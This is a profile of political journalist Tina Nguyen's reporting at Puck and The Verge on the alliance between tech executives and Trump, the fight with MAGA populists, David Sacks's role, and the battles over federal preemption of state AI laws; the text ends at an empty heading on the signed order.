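# Tina Nguyen's reporting on the tech right and AI politics in Washington

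## From conservative media to covering the tech industry's turn to Trump, to early 2025

Tina Nguyen is an American political journalist who covers the alliance between the technology industry and Donald Trump's movement, and the disputes within it. Since February 2025 she has been a senior reporter at The Verge, a technology news site, where she writes Regulator, a weekly newsletter for subscribers. Her author page, The Verge's *Tina Nguyen*, lists the newsletter's subjects as the second Trump administration, political influencers, tech lobbying and the contest between large technology companies and the government. Much of the reporting is about who in Washington does and doesn't want artificial intelligence regulated, and whether states may pass their own AI laws.

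Nguyen began her career in the conservative movement, and several of her classmates, mentors and employers later became public figures in it. That history explains her access and how she reports.

### Career

Nguyen, the daughter of Vietnamese immigrants, grew up in the Boston area. She followed her boyfriend, Charles Johnson, to Claremont McKenna, a small California college with a strong conservative tradition. Johnson later became notorious on the far-right internet. Nguyen said in *Q&A*, a Columbia Journalism Review interview (Joseph, 2024), that the college also attracted her because she was a "Founding Fathers geek" and the campus had research institutes where people studied the American founding for a living.

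Nguyen wanted to be a journalist, and she entered the movement proper through a kind of job advertisement. An institute partly funded by the Koch brothers, industrialists who financed libertarian causes, was looking for young journalists for internships in the summer of 2009. Applicants only had to be "liberty-minded", she told King in *'The MAGA Diaries' dives deep into conservative movement ideology*.

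She went on to the Daily Caller, a conservative news site under its founding editor, Tucker Carlson. The site fired her, but Carlson recommended her for her next job, and she credits him with her eventual move to Vanity Fair. She says she left the movement in 2013, well before Trump ran for president. She was an editor at Mediaite, a site about the news media, where, according to Entity Academy's *Tina Nguyen*, she worked on cable news and current events. She then spent more than four years at Vanity Fair's Hive, covering national politics and Trump's rise. Politico hired her as a White House reporter, and she later became a founding partner of Puck, a subscription news company whose writers share in the business.

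This background helped Nguyen most clearly when Fox News dropped Carlson in 2023. Her mainstream sources assumed he was being defiant to get a better exit package. Nguyen had worked for Carlson and knew how much he disliked taking instructions, so she thought he would give up the money rather than keep quiet through the 2024 election. She told Joseph that events had proved her right.

Nguyen told Joseph that, because of this closeness, she keeps feeling she is betraying her college friends and the people who did her favours. Her account of Carlson's politics is also generous. She thinks critics' anger helped drive him further toward Trump, though she conceded that this might sound like making excuses. Readers can treat her as a good witness to how people on the right understand themselves, but her judgement of how far to blame them is more open to question. She says that she does not advocate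 for the people she covers, and she advises outsiders to read a lot of what conservatives write and ask why they believe it.

### *The MAGA Diaries*

Nguyen published a memoir of these years, *The MAGA Diaries*, in January 2024. The hardback was subtitled *My Surreal Adventures Inside the Right-Wing (and How I Got Out)*. Simon & Schuster's page for the paperback, published a year later, lists a darker subtitle, *Life Among the Fanatics, Extremists, and True Believers that Created the Modern Right*.

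She argues that since the 1960s conservatives have patiently built a system that finds promising students, pays for their internships, gives them mentors and places them in jobs, so that a sympathetic undergraduate can become a staff member, editor or official a few years later. She told King that Trump's power comes from the networks that can turn his ideas into policy, not from ideology. In her account, progressives do this badly because their donors want quick results and will not wait for young people to develop.

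Her own first job is the book's best illustration. According to Publishers Weekly's *The MAGA Diaries* (2023), she got the job, at the Daily Caller, with help from one of her mentors, John Elliott of the Institute for Humane Studies, a libertarian organisation at George Mason University. Years later, news broke that Elliott belonged to a secret circle of journalists who tried to work white-nationalist themes into mainstream conservative media. Nguyen told Joseph that Elliott had used these mentoring networks to pick out potential recruits. The system that had started an ordinary young reporter's career could serve a fringe group just as well, because it ran on personal trust and few people checked what mentors did with it. Nguyen also came to believe that many conservative publications were disguised public relations outfits, funded by right-wing foundations that pressed writers to slant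 their stories.

A memoir cannot show how typical Nguyen's path was or whether the left's networks are really so much weaker. Unlike most accounts of Trump's rise, though, it offers a mechanism that other people's careers could confirm or refute.

Publishers Weekly called *The MAGA Diaries* "entertaining and insightful". Kirkus Reviews gave it a starred review, with one mild complaint that a set of episodic anecdotes is not quite a diary. A larger problem with the title is that Nguyen left conservative media in 2013. Her first-hand account therefore covers the institutions that Trump later took over, and her account of the Trump years relies on reporting, like any other journalist's.

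### Puck and the 2024 campaign

At Puck, Nguyen covered what the company called the political ecosystem of MAGA, Trump's "Make America Great Again" movement. Puck listed her among the writers of *The Best & The Brightest*, its daily political newsletter from Washington.

In her interview with Joseph at the start of the election year, Nguyen said she thought many on the right cared more about fighting "wokeism" than about Trump's false claims about the 2020 election, which reporters had focused on. She defined wokeism as the effort by elite institutions to create more equity at the expense of what Americans see as their ability to get ahead on merit. She added that the idea that Trump was gaining support among minorities baffled mainstream reporters. Trump did gain among Hispanic voters that November. Some of the technology investors who began supporting him that summer gave much the same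 grievance about merit as their reason.

### The tech industry's turn to Trump

Silicon Valley had long backed Democrats, but in 2024 some of its best-known investors and executives publicly supported Trump. One of the early ones was David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had worked at PayPal and co-hosts the podcast *All-In*. BNN Bloomberg (2024) reported in June that Sacks had backed other candidates before settling on Trump. That week, he and another of the podcast's hosts, Chamath Palihapitiya, held a fundraiser for Trump that cost at least $50,000 to attend. Palihapitiya had castigated Trump after the attack on the Capitol on January 6, 2021. Ryan Selkis, a cryptocurrency executive, told Alex Heath, who then covered the industry for The Verge, that Trump had described the Biden administration as out of control with "red tape" and said he would let innovation flourish.

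In March, Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and owner of the social network X, promised not to support a candidate directly. He announced that he "fully endorses" Trump soon after a gunman shot at the candidate on July 13. In *It's Official*, Silverman (2024) considered the endorsement inevitable. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, also announced their support for Trump in July.

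Semafor's *How Trump won, and Biden lost, part of Silicon Valley* (2024) placed this support after the shooting and after Trump's choice of J.D. Vance, a senator and former venture capitalist, as running mate. That order fits Musk's announcement but not Sacks's fundraiser, which came five weeks before the shooting. Vance's selection also looks at least as much like a result of the donors' support as a cause of it. According to The New York Review of Books, Sacks, Musk and Peter Thiel, the investor who co-founded PayPal, all lobbied Trump to put Vance on the ticket. Thiel had already given $15 million to Vance's 2022 Senate campaign, and Sacks had given $1 million. Fortune (2024) reported that Thiel introduced Vance to Trump at Mar-a-Lago in 2021.

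The investors gave several reasons, and Andreessen's were the fullest. *The Rise of the Techno-Tyrants*, a critical study from the Transnational Institute (TNI), a left-leaning research organisation, quotes him as saying that the Biden administration "turned out to be far more radical" than his circle had expected. He meant its new regulations and its enforcement of diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) programmes. He also complained that a generation of graduates had arrived from the top universities believing that technology and capitalism were evil. In May 2024 Andreessen and Horowitz met senior Biden staff at the White House, and what they heard about a second Biden term shocked them. David Friedberg, another *All-In* host, said the industry took more interest in politics because federal officials were taking more interest in the industry.

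Writers sympathetic to the group explain its turn to Trump mainly by culture. The Spectator's *The tech right-MAGA alliance is far from over* argues that the excesses of "wokeness" in Silicon Valley and an attack on merit turned many Democrats against their party.

Critics disputed these reasons. The technology journalist Kara Swisher saw a bid for influence, and told an audience that it was "really problematic" for a very small group of extremely rich people to control access to a candidate (Mathews, 2024, *Tech elites supporting J.D. Vance are 'not here to save you'*). The Intercept's *Tech Billionaires Love Trump Now* (2024) argued that there was no conversion to explain, because right-wing politics in Silicon Valley goes back more than a century.

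The motives are hard to separate, because a founder can resent both regulators and diversity officers. The timing suggests that regulation was the trigger. Andreessen dated the radical turn on campuses to 2013 or earlier, so that grievance alone does not explain a break in the summer of 2024. The White House meeting came only weeks before the endorsements. But this evidence covers only two men, and the explanation comes from Andreessen, who has money at stake in the rules.

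The election returns suggest that the turn to Trump was a movement of tech owners and investors that most of the people living around them did not join. *Even as tech bosses swing to the right* (Riccardi, 2025), an Associated Press report, found that almost seven in ten people in Silicon Valley voted against Trump. This supported the New York Review of Books, which had objected to talk of a "realignment" because the region remained thoroughly Democratic. There was also a split among the industry's leaders. *A post about Kamala Harris pushed a long-simmering feud between tech execs* (Confino, 2024) describes a public row that began when Sacks called Joe Biden's withdrawal from the race a "coup". Parker Conrad, whom Sacks had replaced as head of the software company Zenefits, replied that coups were Sacks's speciality, and the investor Paul Graham took Conrad's side. Most of that argument concerned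 an eight-year-old business grudge, so it is much weaker evidence of an ideological divide than the election returns.

### The factions at the start of 2025

After the election, in November, Trump chose Musk to run the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), an effort to cut federal spending and staff, and in December he named Sacks the White House "AI and crypto czar". The first open fight between these new allies and Trump's older supporters began over Christmas, when a social media post about American culture by Vivek Ramaswamy, whom Trump had picked to lead DOGE with Musk, set off an argument over visas for skilled foreign workers. Axios' *MAGA civil war breaks out over American "mediocrity" culture* (2024) described a basic contradiction behind the fight: a movement that rose on working-class votes had come under the control of billionaires, many of them immigrants.

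Steve Bannon, a former Trump strategist with a popular podcast, spoke for the other side. OPB's *Steve Bannon says MAGA populism will win* (2025) describes him on the eve of the inauguration, celebrating a populist revolution while Musk, Jeff Bezos of Amazon and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta prepared to attend. Bannon called them "oligarchs", the word Biden had used in his farewell address.

Two groups in these quarrels, the tech right and MAGA populists, recur in coverage of AI politics. The tech right consists of the technology investors and executives who backed Trump in 2024 or aligned with his administration afterwards, and who mostly want light regulation of AI. MAGA populists, whose best-known voice is Bannon, are the part of Trump's movement that distrusts large technology companies and wants the government to restrain them.

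Two other groups are named for their views on AI, whatever their members' party. Accelerationists, who include many on the tech right, want companies to develop AI as fast as possible, with few legal limits. AI safety advocates are groups and researchers who want limits or tests on AI because it might cause severe harm. A populist who is hostile to the companies can therefore support the same bill as a safety advocate who fears what those companies are building, even if the two disagree about nearly everything else.

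Much of the fighting has been over preemption, the principle under the US Constitution that a valid federal law overrides a conflicting state law. A company that faces different AI rules in many states can escape all of them at once if Congress preempts them, and it gains most if Congress puts little in their place.

Polling gave the populists some support. In late January 2025, Puck and Echelon Insights asked likely voters to choose between two statements about technology billionaires. Voters preferred, by 56% to 31%, the one saying that such people should not get too close to the president. Hamby and Sherman reported the result in *The Best & The Brightest* and warned that Trump might be sowing a populist backlash. The question linked closeness with danger and bought access, so its wording probably produced some of the unease it measured, though the margin is wide.

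Nguyen started at The Verge in the last week of that February (Roush, 2025, *The Verge hires Nguyen as a senior reporter*). Explaining her new beat in The Verge's announcement, she said that social media had kept far-right politicians relevant when official Washington tried to exile them, and that cheap electronics had given podcasters more reach than a television studio. She said a president who pressured the right billionaire owner of a platform or AI company could change millions of minds overnight and collect some money in the process. Nguyen began from the possibility that Trump would have power over the rich, while Swisher and the voters in Puck's poll worried about the rich gaining power over him.

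## Tech executives against MAGA populists, February 2025 to early 2026

Nguyen brought a thesis to The Verge: "Technology is transforming human behavior, and human behavior shapes politics." She also expected Trump to act for the voters whose discontent, much of it aimed at large technology companies, had helped return him to office. She recalled both ideas in December 2025 in the year's last issue of The Verge's Regulator, *How Silicon Valley turned Trump into a fellow broligarch* (2025), but by then she no longer expected Trump to act for those voters.

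Bannon had been more certain than Nguyen. Before the inauguration, he told ABC News that Trump had broken the "oligarchs" and that "they surrendered" (Bartash and Fayeulle, *Bannon says tech billionaires have 'surrendered' to Trump*, 2025).

### Musk and DOGE

When The Verge announced Nguyen's hiring, it said her coverage would include Musk's "takeover of the federal government". It was hard to establish what job Musk held. The White House's legal position was that he did not technically run DOGE, but Trump then said publicly that he had put Musk in charge. *Trump directly contradicts White House over who really runs DOGE* (Botros and Ivanova, 2025) describes the contradiction.

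Nguyen found the same confusion among lobbyists, whose job was to know what the government would do next. A month into Trump's term, they could not say whether an agency was about to lose its deputy head or whether a tariff would take effect. In *How the MAGA goon squad became tech lobbyists*, Nguyen (2025) recalled a lobbyist for a large technology company telling her that firms could live with policies they disliked if those policies stayed consistent.

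The turmoil also affected ordinary government services. In a short post that spring, Nguyen reported that the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, whose data weather forecasters use, had saved its cloud contract with Amazon at the last minute. She blamed cuts to federal IT budgets and did not mention DOGE.

Other journalists did the detailed reporting on AI inside federal agencies. ProPublica, citing Wired, lists a 22-year-old DOGE employee, Christopher Sweet, who joined the housing department to review its regulations with AI. Nguyen's colleague Lauren Feiner reported that agencies could use OpenAI's and Anthropic's chatbots for $1 a year. The companies hoped that agencies would come to depend on the service and later pay much more. Feiner also examined 1,000 pages of documents about DOGE's work at the Federal Communications Commission, but Nguyen told Regulator's readers that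 they revealed little about what DOGE had done there. Nguyen focused on the rivalry around Musk, and her main report on it concerned copyright.

### The Library of Congress dispute

The US Copyright Office, which is part of the Library of Congress, publishes its interpretation of copyright law. On May 8, 2025, Trump fired Carla Hayden, the Librarian of Congress. The next day the office released a report on AI and copyright, and by May 10 an assistant to the president had fired the office's head, Shira Perlmutter. On May 12 Trump named Todd Blanche, the deputy attorney general, as acting Librarian, according to Michigan Public (2025).

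AI companies often train their models on copyrighted work without paying for it. They defend this as fair use, an exception in US law that permits some copying without the owner's permission. The Copyright Office concluded that whether such training is fair use depends on the case. But it found that commercial use of huge quantities of protected work to produce material that competes with the originals went beyond fair use, especially when a company had obtained the work illegally. The office said it was too early for the government to intervene because licensing deals were already spreading. Courts do not have to follow the office's view, though judges were then hearing cases on this question.

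Nguyen reported in *Elon Musk's apparent power play at the Copyright Office completely backfired* that her sources were convinced Musk and Sacks had driven the firings to remove an obstacle to free training data. Paul Perkins and Brian Nieves then arrived at the office with letters appointing them to run it. They came from the Justice Department and had the populists' approval, though their arrival at first looked like the completion of a DOGE takeover. Nieves had worked on congressional investigations of Big Tech. Blanche, their intended superior, oversaw the government's side of a case against Google, and a lobbyist told Nguyen that he was "there to stick it to tech".

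Nguyen attributed the appointments to a weekend of intense lobbying by populist Republicans and by conservative media companies, which protect their copyrights as closely as other publishers do. Her main named source was Mike Davis, an antitrust adviser to Trump who runs the Article III Project, a conservative legal group. He rejected the argument that competition with China justified taking people's work. Davis complained online that "tech bros" were going to steal creators' copyrights, and Trump reposted the complaint.

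The three appointees' backgrounds are on record and support Nguyen's central finding that the new men were unfriendly to the AI industry. Her evidence about who arranged the firings is weaker. The sources who blamed Musk and Sacks were anonymous, and two Democrats who publicly blamed Musk, Representative Joe Morelle and Senator Ron Wyden, were only inferring his role. Musk and his AI company, xAI, did not answer her request for comment. The Verge may have revised its headline, since PetaPixel's *Democrats and Republicans Unwilling to Hand Copyright Office to Big Tech* (2025), a summary from May 14, gives it without the word "apparent".

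People close to the office gave Publishers Weekly a different account of the timing. They said Perlmutter had probably heard she was about to lose her job and released the report early to get it on the record, according to an extract reprinted by NISO (2025), a standards body for libraries and publishers. These sources were anonymous too, but their account explains why the office put out an unfinished "pre-publication" text. The head of the Authors Alliance told Michigan Public he did not think the office had ever done that before. If the sources were right, the report did not cause the dismissal, though Musk or Sacks could still have wanted Perlmutter gone for other reasons.

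Nguyen was right to be cautious when she called the appointments a win for the populists "even if nothing further happens". Library staff called the Capitol Police, and Perkins and Nieves left voluntarily, according to Publishers Weekly's *Fired Copyright Chief Sues in Federal Court to Get Job Back* (2025). The Library accepted Hayden's removal but kept Blanche and Perkins out of the acting posts, as Jotwell, a journal that reviews legal scholarship, recounts. Perlmutter sued, and a divided appeals court sided with her. The administration took the matter to the Supreme Court, and neither faction had gained control of the office.

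One of Nguyen's sources said that a lobbyist who gets an official fired does not necessarily choose the successor, who may be worse. That seems to describe Musk's power in the spring of 2025, if he was behind the firings at all.

Musk, who had spent nearly $300 million supporting Trump and other Republicans in 2024, broke with the president over a tax and spending bill and promised to campaign against any Republican who voted for it. Bannon called for the government to investigate and deport Musk and seize his rocket company, SpaceX. Charlie Kirk, another leading activist, urged Trump and Musk to make up, according to Axios' *MAGA's mutually assured destruction* (2025).

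### Bannon at the Little Tech summit

In the spring of 2025 Nguyen titled an article *The MAGA-tech situationship*, after the slang for a romance that neither person will define. Populists, meanwhile, were looking for allies on the left. On April 2, Y Combinator, an investor in start-ups, held a "Little Tech" summit in Washington for people who wanted to curb the largest tech companies. Start-ups have their own reason to want this, since they often depend on platforms that those companies control.

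Lina Khan had led the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) under Biden and brought major cases against technology companies. Bannon greeted her with "My girl!" and told her his side wanted her back. Khan replied that everyone was relying on him to keep the populist wing fighting, according to Semafor.

Khan was less cordial about the administration. Feiner reported in *Trump's chaos is threatening the bipartisan movement to break up Big Tech* that Khan denounced Trump's attempt to fire two Democratic FTC commissioners. She argued that checking monopolies takes a working government, which Trump was dismantling. Andrew Ferguson, her Republican successor, had spoken on stage about an aggressive approach to the companies. Feiner asked him afterwards what he would do if Trump ordered him to drop a case such as the one against Meta. Ferguson doubted that Trump would, but said it was important to "obey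 lawful orders". Soon afterwards, a CNN reporter posted that Zuckerberg was in the West Wing. The Wall Street Journal later reported that he was there trying to talk his way out of the trial.

He failed, and the case went on. But Ferguson's answer showed that the populists' position was weak, because their allies running the antitrust agencies would do what Trump told them.

### NatCon, September 2025

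By September many populists objected to AI itself as well as to the size of the tech companies. NatCon, the National Conservatism Conference, is an annual meeting of the movement's intellectuals, activists and officials. Nguyen reported in *MAGA populists call for holy war against Big Tech* that nearly half the panels at the fifth conference were explicitly about technology and that almost every speaker distrusted the industry.

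Her main scene took place on the first afternoon, just after a speech by Shyam Sankar, chief technology officer of Palantir, a data and AI company that works for the government. Sankar had compared technology founders to the Founding Fathers. Geoffrey Miller, a psychology professor at the University of New Mexico, took the microphone and told him that the AI industry shared "virtually no ideological overlap with national conservatism". Miller called the industry largely globalist, secular and liberal. He said its leaders wanted mass unemployment and a form of communism in which people would live on a universal basic income, and that they saw humanity as a "bootloader" (the small program that starts up a computer) for artificial superintelligence. Hours earlier, on a panel called "AI and the American Soul", he had urged populists to wage a literal holy war on AI developers as "betrayers of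 our species, traitors to our nation, apostates to our faith".

Sankar conceded that secular Silicon Valley had filled a "God-shaped hole" with belief in artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people at most mental work. But he denied that using AI committed anyone to transhumanism, the idea that technology should enhance human beings beyond their natural limits. He presented AI as a tool for enterprising Americans. The two men disagreed about whether a conservative can accept the technology without accepting its builders' beliefs.

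Other speakers raised the religious objection. Rachel Bovard of the Conservative Partnership Institute, a Washington organisation that supports the movement, opened the conference by saying that "there is no such thing as a transhuman conservative". On this view, human nature comes from God, so engineers should not try to improve it.

Parents had more immediate worries, including children's addiction to social media and chatbots marketed to the young. Michael Toscano, who directs the Family First Technology Initiative, attacked the usual argument for developing AI quickly, that America must beat China and grow its economy. He thought this would mean families giving up a happier future for their children and grandchildren. Toscano also wanted conservatives to work with labour unions, which he said had long experience of confronting technological change. This was a radical proposal in a movement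 that had usually treated unions as enemies.

Bannon gave the closing remarks. He granted that AI might have tremendous benefits, but called its risks "a downside that nobody understands and nobody can articulate". He said he did not want "folks on the spectrum in Silicon Valley", whose loyalty to the United States he doubted, making decisions for Americans, and the crowd applauded. The following month he signed a statement against developing superintelligence without confidence that it would be safe.

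Dean Ball, a former AI adviser in Trump's White House and one of the few optimists at the conference, told Nguyen that he could have a reasonable discussion with other conservatives about how to make chatbots safer for children. He did not think it could achieve much if their real aim was "a sort of religious war against technology and technologists". That description fits Miller, who had asked for a holy war, but it fits Toscano badly, because his complaints about children and jobs suggest laws that a legislature could debate and amend, whatever faith lies behind them.

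Ball traced the hostility to a belief, which he considered accurate for a long time, that technology companies colluded to silence conservatives. Semafor went further in February 2026, arguing that Trump's interest in antitrust had only ever been about online speech. Musk had bought Twitter, now X, and Meta and YouTube had stopped trying to control political speech, so officials considered the problem largely solved. Semafor was describing officials who had resented losing their accounts and now had them back, while Ball was describing the social conservatives at NatCon, who were now more concerned with chatbots and children. This difference helps explain how the companies' position in the White House could improve while anger at them grew in the movement.

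Social conservatives may still dislike Musk, but they could not keep him away from Trump, which undercuts one of Ball's claims. In Nguyen's paraphrase, Ball said that the right's antipathy to AI had "permanently exiled" Musk, who lost its goodwill when xAI released sexualised chatbot characters. Yet Vice President J.D. Vance had made calls to contain the damage after Musk announced plans for a third party, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *How Vance brokered a truce between Trump and Musk* (2025). By November, Musk and Trump again seemed to be working "hand in glove", according to Wright and Fenster's *The Intra-MAGA fight over AI* (2025).

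A conference of activists is also a poor sample of Republican voters. Wright and Fenster cite a June 2025 Pew Research poll in which supporters of both parties were divided about AI, whereas the activists at NatCon were nearly unanimous. Republicans had become less concerned after Trump went from echoing public anxiety about AI to sharing his donors' optimism, which suggests that some of them take their view of AI from him. Wright and Fenster were struck that more had not followed him.

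Voters look closer to the conference when pollsters ask about rules. *'Smart Republicans Are Terrified'* (Winsor, 2026) reports that by September 2026 overwhelming majorities of Republicans, Democrats and independents wanted tougher AI rules. A voter can want tougher rules without thinking AI developers are apostates, so these majorities are far better evidence of support for Toscano's programme than for Miller's.

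### How Big Tech outmanoeuvred the populists

In October Nguyen discussed the split on The Nation's podcast *The Growing Divide Between MAGA and Big Tech* (2025). The magazine illustrated it with a photograph of Zuckerberg speaking to Trump at a White House dinner on September 4, the same day Toscano addressed NatCon.

Nguyen had already written in August that Washington now had two unwritten policies: a company could get almost anything by enriching Trump and his family or by hiring one of his associates as a lobbyist. Meta had put two Trump allies on its board and hired the chief reporter of the Daily Caller, Nguyen's old employer. She admitted it was hard to say whether this had worked, because the antitrust case against Meta was still going.

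Her stronger example came from The Wall Street Journal. Hewlett Packard Enterprise, which makes business computing equipment, had hired two Trump allies to win the Justice Department's approval for its purchase of Juniper Networks by going over the head of Gail Slater, the department's antitrust chief. One of the two was Mike Davis, the leading critic of Big Tech in Nguyen's May reporting on the copyright dispute. Roger Alford, a deputy of Slater's whom the department had fired, alleged that the lobbyists had made a secret deal with an aide to the attorney general. The department replied that it had decided the merger on its merits and accused Alford of self-promotion. Whoever was right, at least one technology company had been able to hire a populist for his connections.

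In the same issue, Alex Heath, then The Verge's deputy editor, told Nguyen she was wrong to look for principles the tech executives had abandoned. He said political reporters assume people act on values, but in his experience the executives had only ever cared about making money, and Trump wanted to use their power rather than reduce it. Heath's account matched the events of the rest of the year better than Nguyen's original expectation.

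In her December column, Nguyen wrote that Trump was "all too happy" to help AI's billionaire creators take over. She considered campaign donations and super PACs, which may raise and spend unlimited sums but may not coordinate with candidates, a normal part of politics. She found it unusual that the industry was trying to remove any law that might limit it. Companies had asked Congress to stop states from writing AI laws, without proposing a federal replacement. After that failed, they had persuaded Trump to sign an executive order against the states. They had also suggested that the Federal Communications Commission could regulate AI under its telecoms powers, and had convinced many in Washington that competition with China required these measures.

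Most of these examples are attempts, and several failed. Nguyen had reported in July, in *The unholy alliance that killed the AI moratorium*, how Bannon helped defeat the first proposal in Congress. In the column, she also stated as fact that the industry had "tried taking over" the Library of Congress, although in May she had attributed that claim to her sources. The column's best evidence is the executive order, because the companies needed only Trump to get it.

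Nguyen's *One year in, Big Tech has out-maneuvered MAGA populists*, published in The Verge in January 2026, begins with Bannon's delight a year earlier at seeing executives swarming around Trump. He took their presence as surrender, but it turned out to be the start of their influence.

Other reporters had reached much the same conclusion. In Axios's *How AI fractured the bipartisan anti-Big Tech alliance* (2025), Douglas Farrar, an FTC official under Biden, said the populists seemed to have lost their influence over Trump's agenda. Farrar was a political opponent, but his view gained support in February 2026, when the administration forced out Slater, whose nomination Trump had announced with an attack on Big Tech.

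The companies' victories in court are weaker evidence. Axios' *Big Tech vanquishes Washington* (2025) lists the government's defeat in the Meta case and its failure to make Google sell Chrome, but judges decided both after Trump's officials had continued to press the cases. The article does report that the alliance against the companies split because prominent critics of Big Tech, including Vance, were also advocates of AI. That political cause fits Nguyen's account.

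The companies' advantage depended heavily on Trump and on a friendly Congress. After Democrats swept the midterm elections in November 2026, helped by anger over data centres and fear of AI, some technology leaders began planning a "dramatic shift in strategy", according to a Washington Post report quoted in Political Wire's *Silicon Valley's Trump-Era Playbook Is Falling Apart* (2026).

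## David Sacks and the fight over state AI laws, May 2025 to mid-2026

Technology companies first tried to escape state AI laws through Congress. In May 2025 the House passed Trump's budget bill with an AI moratorium, a ten-year ban on states enforcing their own AI laws. Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, championed the idea in the Senate, where it became a condition on federal money. Under the last drafts, only states that accepted a share of $500 million in new broadband funds would have risked their broadband grants, according to *Legal Issues Raised by the Proposed Executive Order on AI Preemption* (Bullock, 2025).

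Nguyen opened her account of the moratorium's defeat with a phone call at eight on a Monday morning, during the Senate's debate. Mike Davis asked Bannon for the first hour of his show, *War Room*, to attack the moratorium. "We have to go in hard on this thing," Davis said. The story of the call came from Bannon, who had reason to make his show sound decisive. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, led the opposition inside the Senate, according to Schneier on Security's *Against the Federal Moratorium on State-Level Regulation of AI*. On July 1 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the moratorium. Opposition was narrower than that count suggests, since Cruz voted with the majority once he had lost.

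Republicans tried again in November, when Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, said they might attach a moratorium to the must-pass annual defence bill. Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* that they were circulating the language. Senate Democrats resisted, according to The American Prospect's *Big Tech Poised to Win Immunity Shield From State AI Regulation* (2025). Some Republicans also resisted, including Governors Ron DeSantis of Florida and Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas.

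In The Verge's *Both sides of the aisle hate the AI moratorium* (2025), Brendan Steinhauser explained the Republican resistance to the moratorium. Steinhauser is a Republican strategist who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, a bipartisan group that wants safeguards on the technology. Conservative states had passed their own AI laws and were proud of them, and their legislators and voters had much the same worries about children and religion as the speakers at NatCon. Nine Republicans and seven Democrats in the 31-member Texas Senate signed a joint letter to their US senators during the dispute. Steinhauser said Cruz sincerely believed that America had to race China and could not make a deal to avoid building superintelligence. Congress left the moratorium out of the defence bill.

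### The draft order of November 19

The White House's backup plan was an executive order against state AI laws. The Information, Reuters and Semafor reported that Trump might issue one, and Transformer, a publication on AI policy, was the first to print the full draft, dated November 19. Nguyen also obtained a copy and described it in *Here's the Trump executive order that would ban state AI laws*.

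That headline overstated the president's power. An executive order directs federal officials but cannot cancel a state law, as Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI, a research organisation, explained to Nguyen in The Verge's *What the leaked AI executive order tells us*. The draft would have directed officials to act against the states in other ways.

The attorney general would have had 30 days to set up an AI Litigation Task Force solely to challenge state AI laws. The commerce secretary would have had 90 days to list the state laws that conflicted with Trump's policy. States on the list would have lost some of their money from BEAD, a $42.45 billion federal broadband programme, and every agency would have had to consider withholding other discretionary grants from states with such laws. The FTC would have explained when state laws requiring changes to an AI model's "truthful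 outputs" force companies to deceive people, which federal law forbids. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) would have considered a national disclosure standard for AI models that would override state rules.

In *David Sacks tried to kill state AI laws*, Nguyen looked at who would do this work. Four agencies had jobs: the Justice and Commerce departments, the FTC and the FCC. She noticed that the draft did not mention four bodies with relevant expertise:

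- the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which had worked on AI risk under Biden
- the Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), which coordinates technology policy in the White House
- the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA)
- the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's centre for testing AI models

Under the order, Sacks would have advised throughout. He was a special government employee, a temporary official who may keep private work and serve at most 130 days a year. Nguyen concluded that the order would have made him the country's "AI policy gatekeeper".

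The published text of the draft order supports much of Nguyen's account. *Rumored Trump EO* reproduces Transformer's copy, though the person who posted it converted the file with ChatGPT and only skimmed the result for errors. Nguyen wrote that every directive required officials to consult Sacks, but the section on grants did not mention him. He would have been one of four White House advisers consulted on the lawsuits and the list of state laws. His position was stronger on national rules, where he was the only adviser named for the work at the FTC and FCC and would have drafted a bill for Congress with the head of legislative affairs.

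Nguyen's point about the missing agencies is weaker. The draft did include the president's science and technology assistant, Michael Kratsios, who also ran OSTP. CAISI is part of NIST, which is part of the Commerce Department, so the commerce secretary could have used both. The draft also cited the statute that sets out NIST's functions. Only CISA was absent altogether, and a cybersecurity agency has little to contribute to lawsuits against states.

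Nguyen relied on one unnamed "tech policy adviser close to the White House" for her account of Sacks's motives. The adviser called "power grab" too strong a term and preferred "consolidation", yet The Verge put "Big Tech power grab" in the headline of her newsletter. The same adviser told her that holdovers from the Biden administration and MAGA officials who distrusted technology companies had formed an informal alliance against Sacks within the government. Such an alliance is plausible, but readers can't check it as they can check the draft. Nguyen also inferred from the leak that someone in the administration "deeply, deeply loathes" Sacks. That was a guess about the leaker's motive, and several newsrooms had the story.

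Trump was expected to sign on Friday, November 21, but did not. Nguyen's headline said the plan "blew up in his face", but the article said only that the industry's allies had backed off temporarily.

### Sacks's investments and his defenders

On November 30, The New York Times published a long investigation of Sacks. Gizmodo's *Silicon Valley Ghouls Melt Down Over Report on David Sacks' Business Conflicts* (2025) reported that he had more than 430 investments in cryptocurrency and AI companies while shaping policy on both. emptywheel's *David Sacks and the Entire American Tech Stack Win!* (2025), a hostile commentary, highlighted the newspaper's account of a deal to share AI technology with the United Arab Emirates. Sacks's spokesperson said he wanted "the entire American tech stack to win", meaning American chips, software and models together.

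Sacks denied having a conflict of interest, hired a defamation firm and demanded that the newspaper abandon the story. Technology executives, including OpenAI head Sam Altman, praised him on X. In The Verge's *Why is Silicon Valley rallying behind David Sacks?*, Nguyen asked Ryan Mac, one of the Times reporters, about the response. Mac thought the executives saw Sacks as "their guy in the White House". He said they had learned that they could influence Washington and were treating it like any other market open to disruption. He added that Sacks had supported Hillary Clinton in 2016 and DeSantis early in the 2024 race, but could not explain why Trump forgave this when similar histories had damaged other people.

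Nguyen wrote that Sacks had not disputed the facts in the story, and Mac said nobody had found an error in it. But Mac was vouching for his own work, and Nguyen did not interview any of the executives who had defended Sacks. An investor can hold hundreds of stakes without making a particular decision to benefit them, and the column did not connect a specific investment to a specific policy. The column did show that leading figures in the industry thought Sacks's position was worth defending in public.

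Readers who already distrusted The Verge could use her hostile tone to dismiss reporting that was mostly sound. She joked that Sacks had "an awful lot of aura farming to do" to match Musk's fame. The next week's issue opened with a message for him, "we said what we said", and described Trump's presidency as running on "tyrannical vibes and Diet Coke". The hostility may also have affected her judgement, since her mistakes about the draft all made Sacks look more powerful than the text did.

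### The signed order

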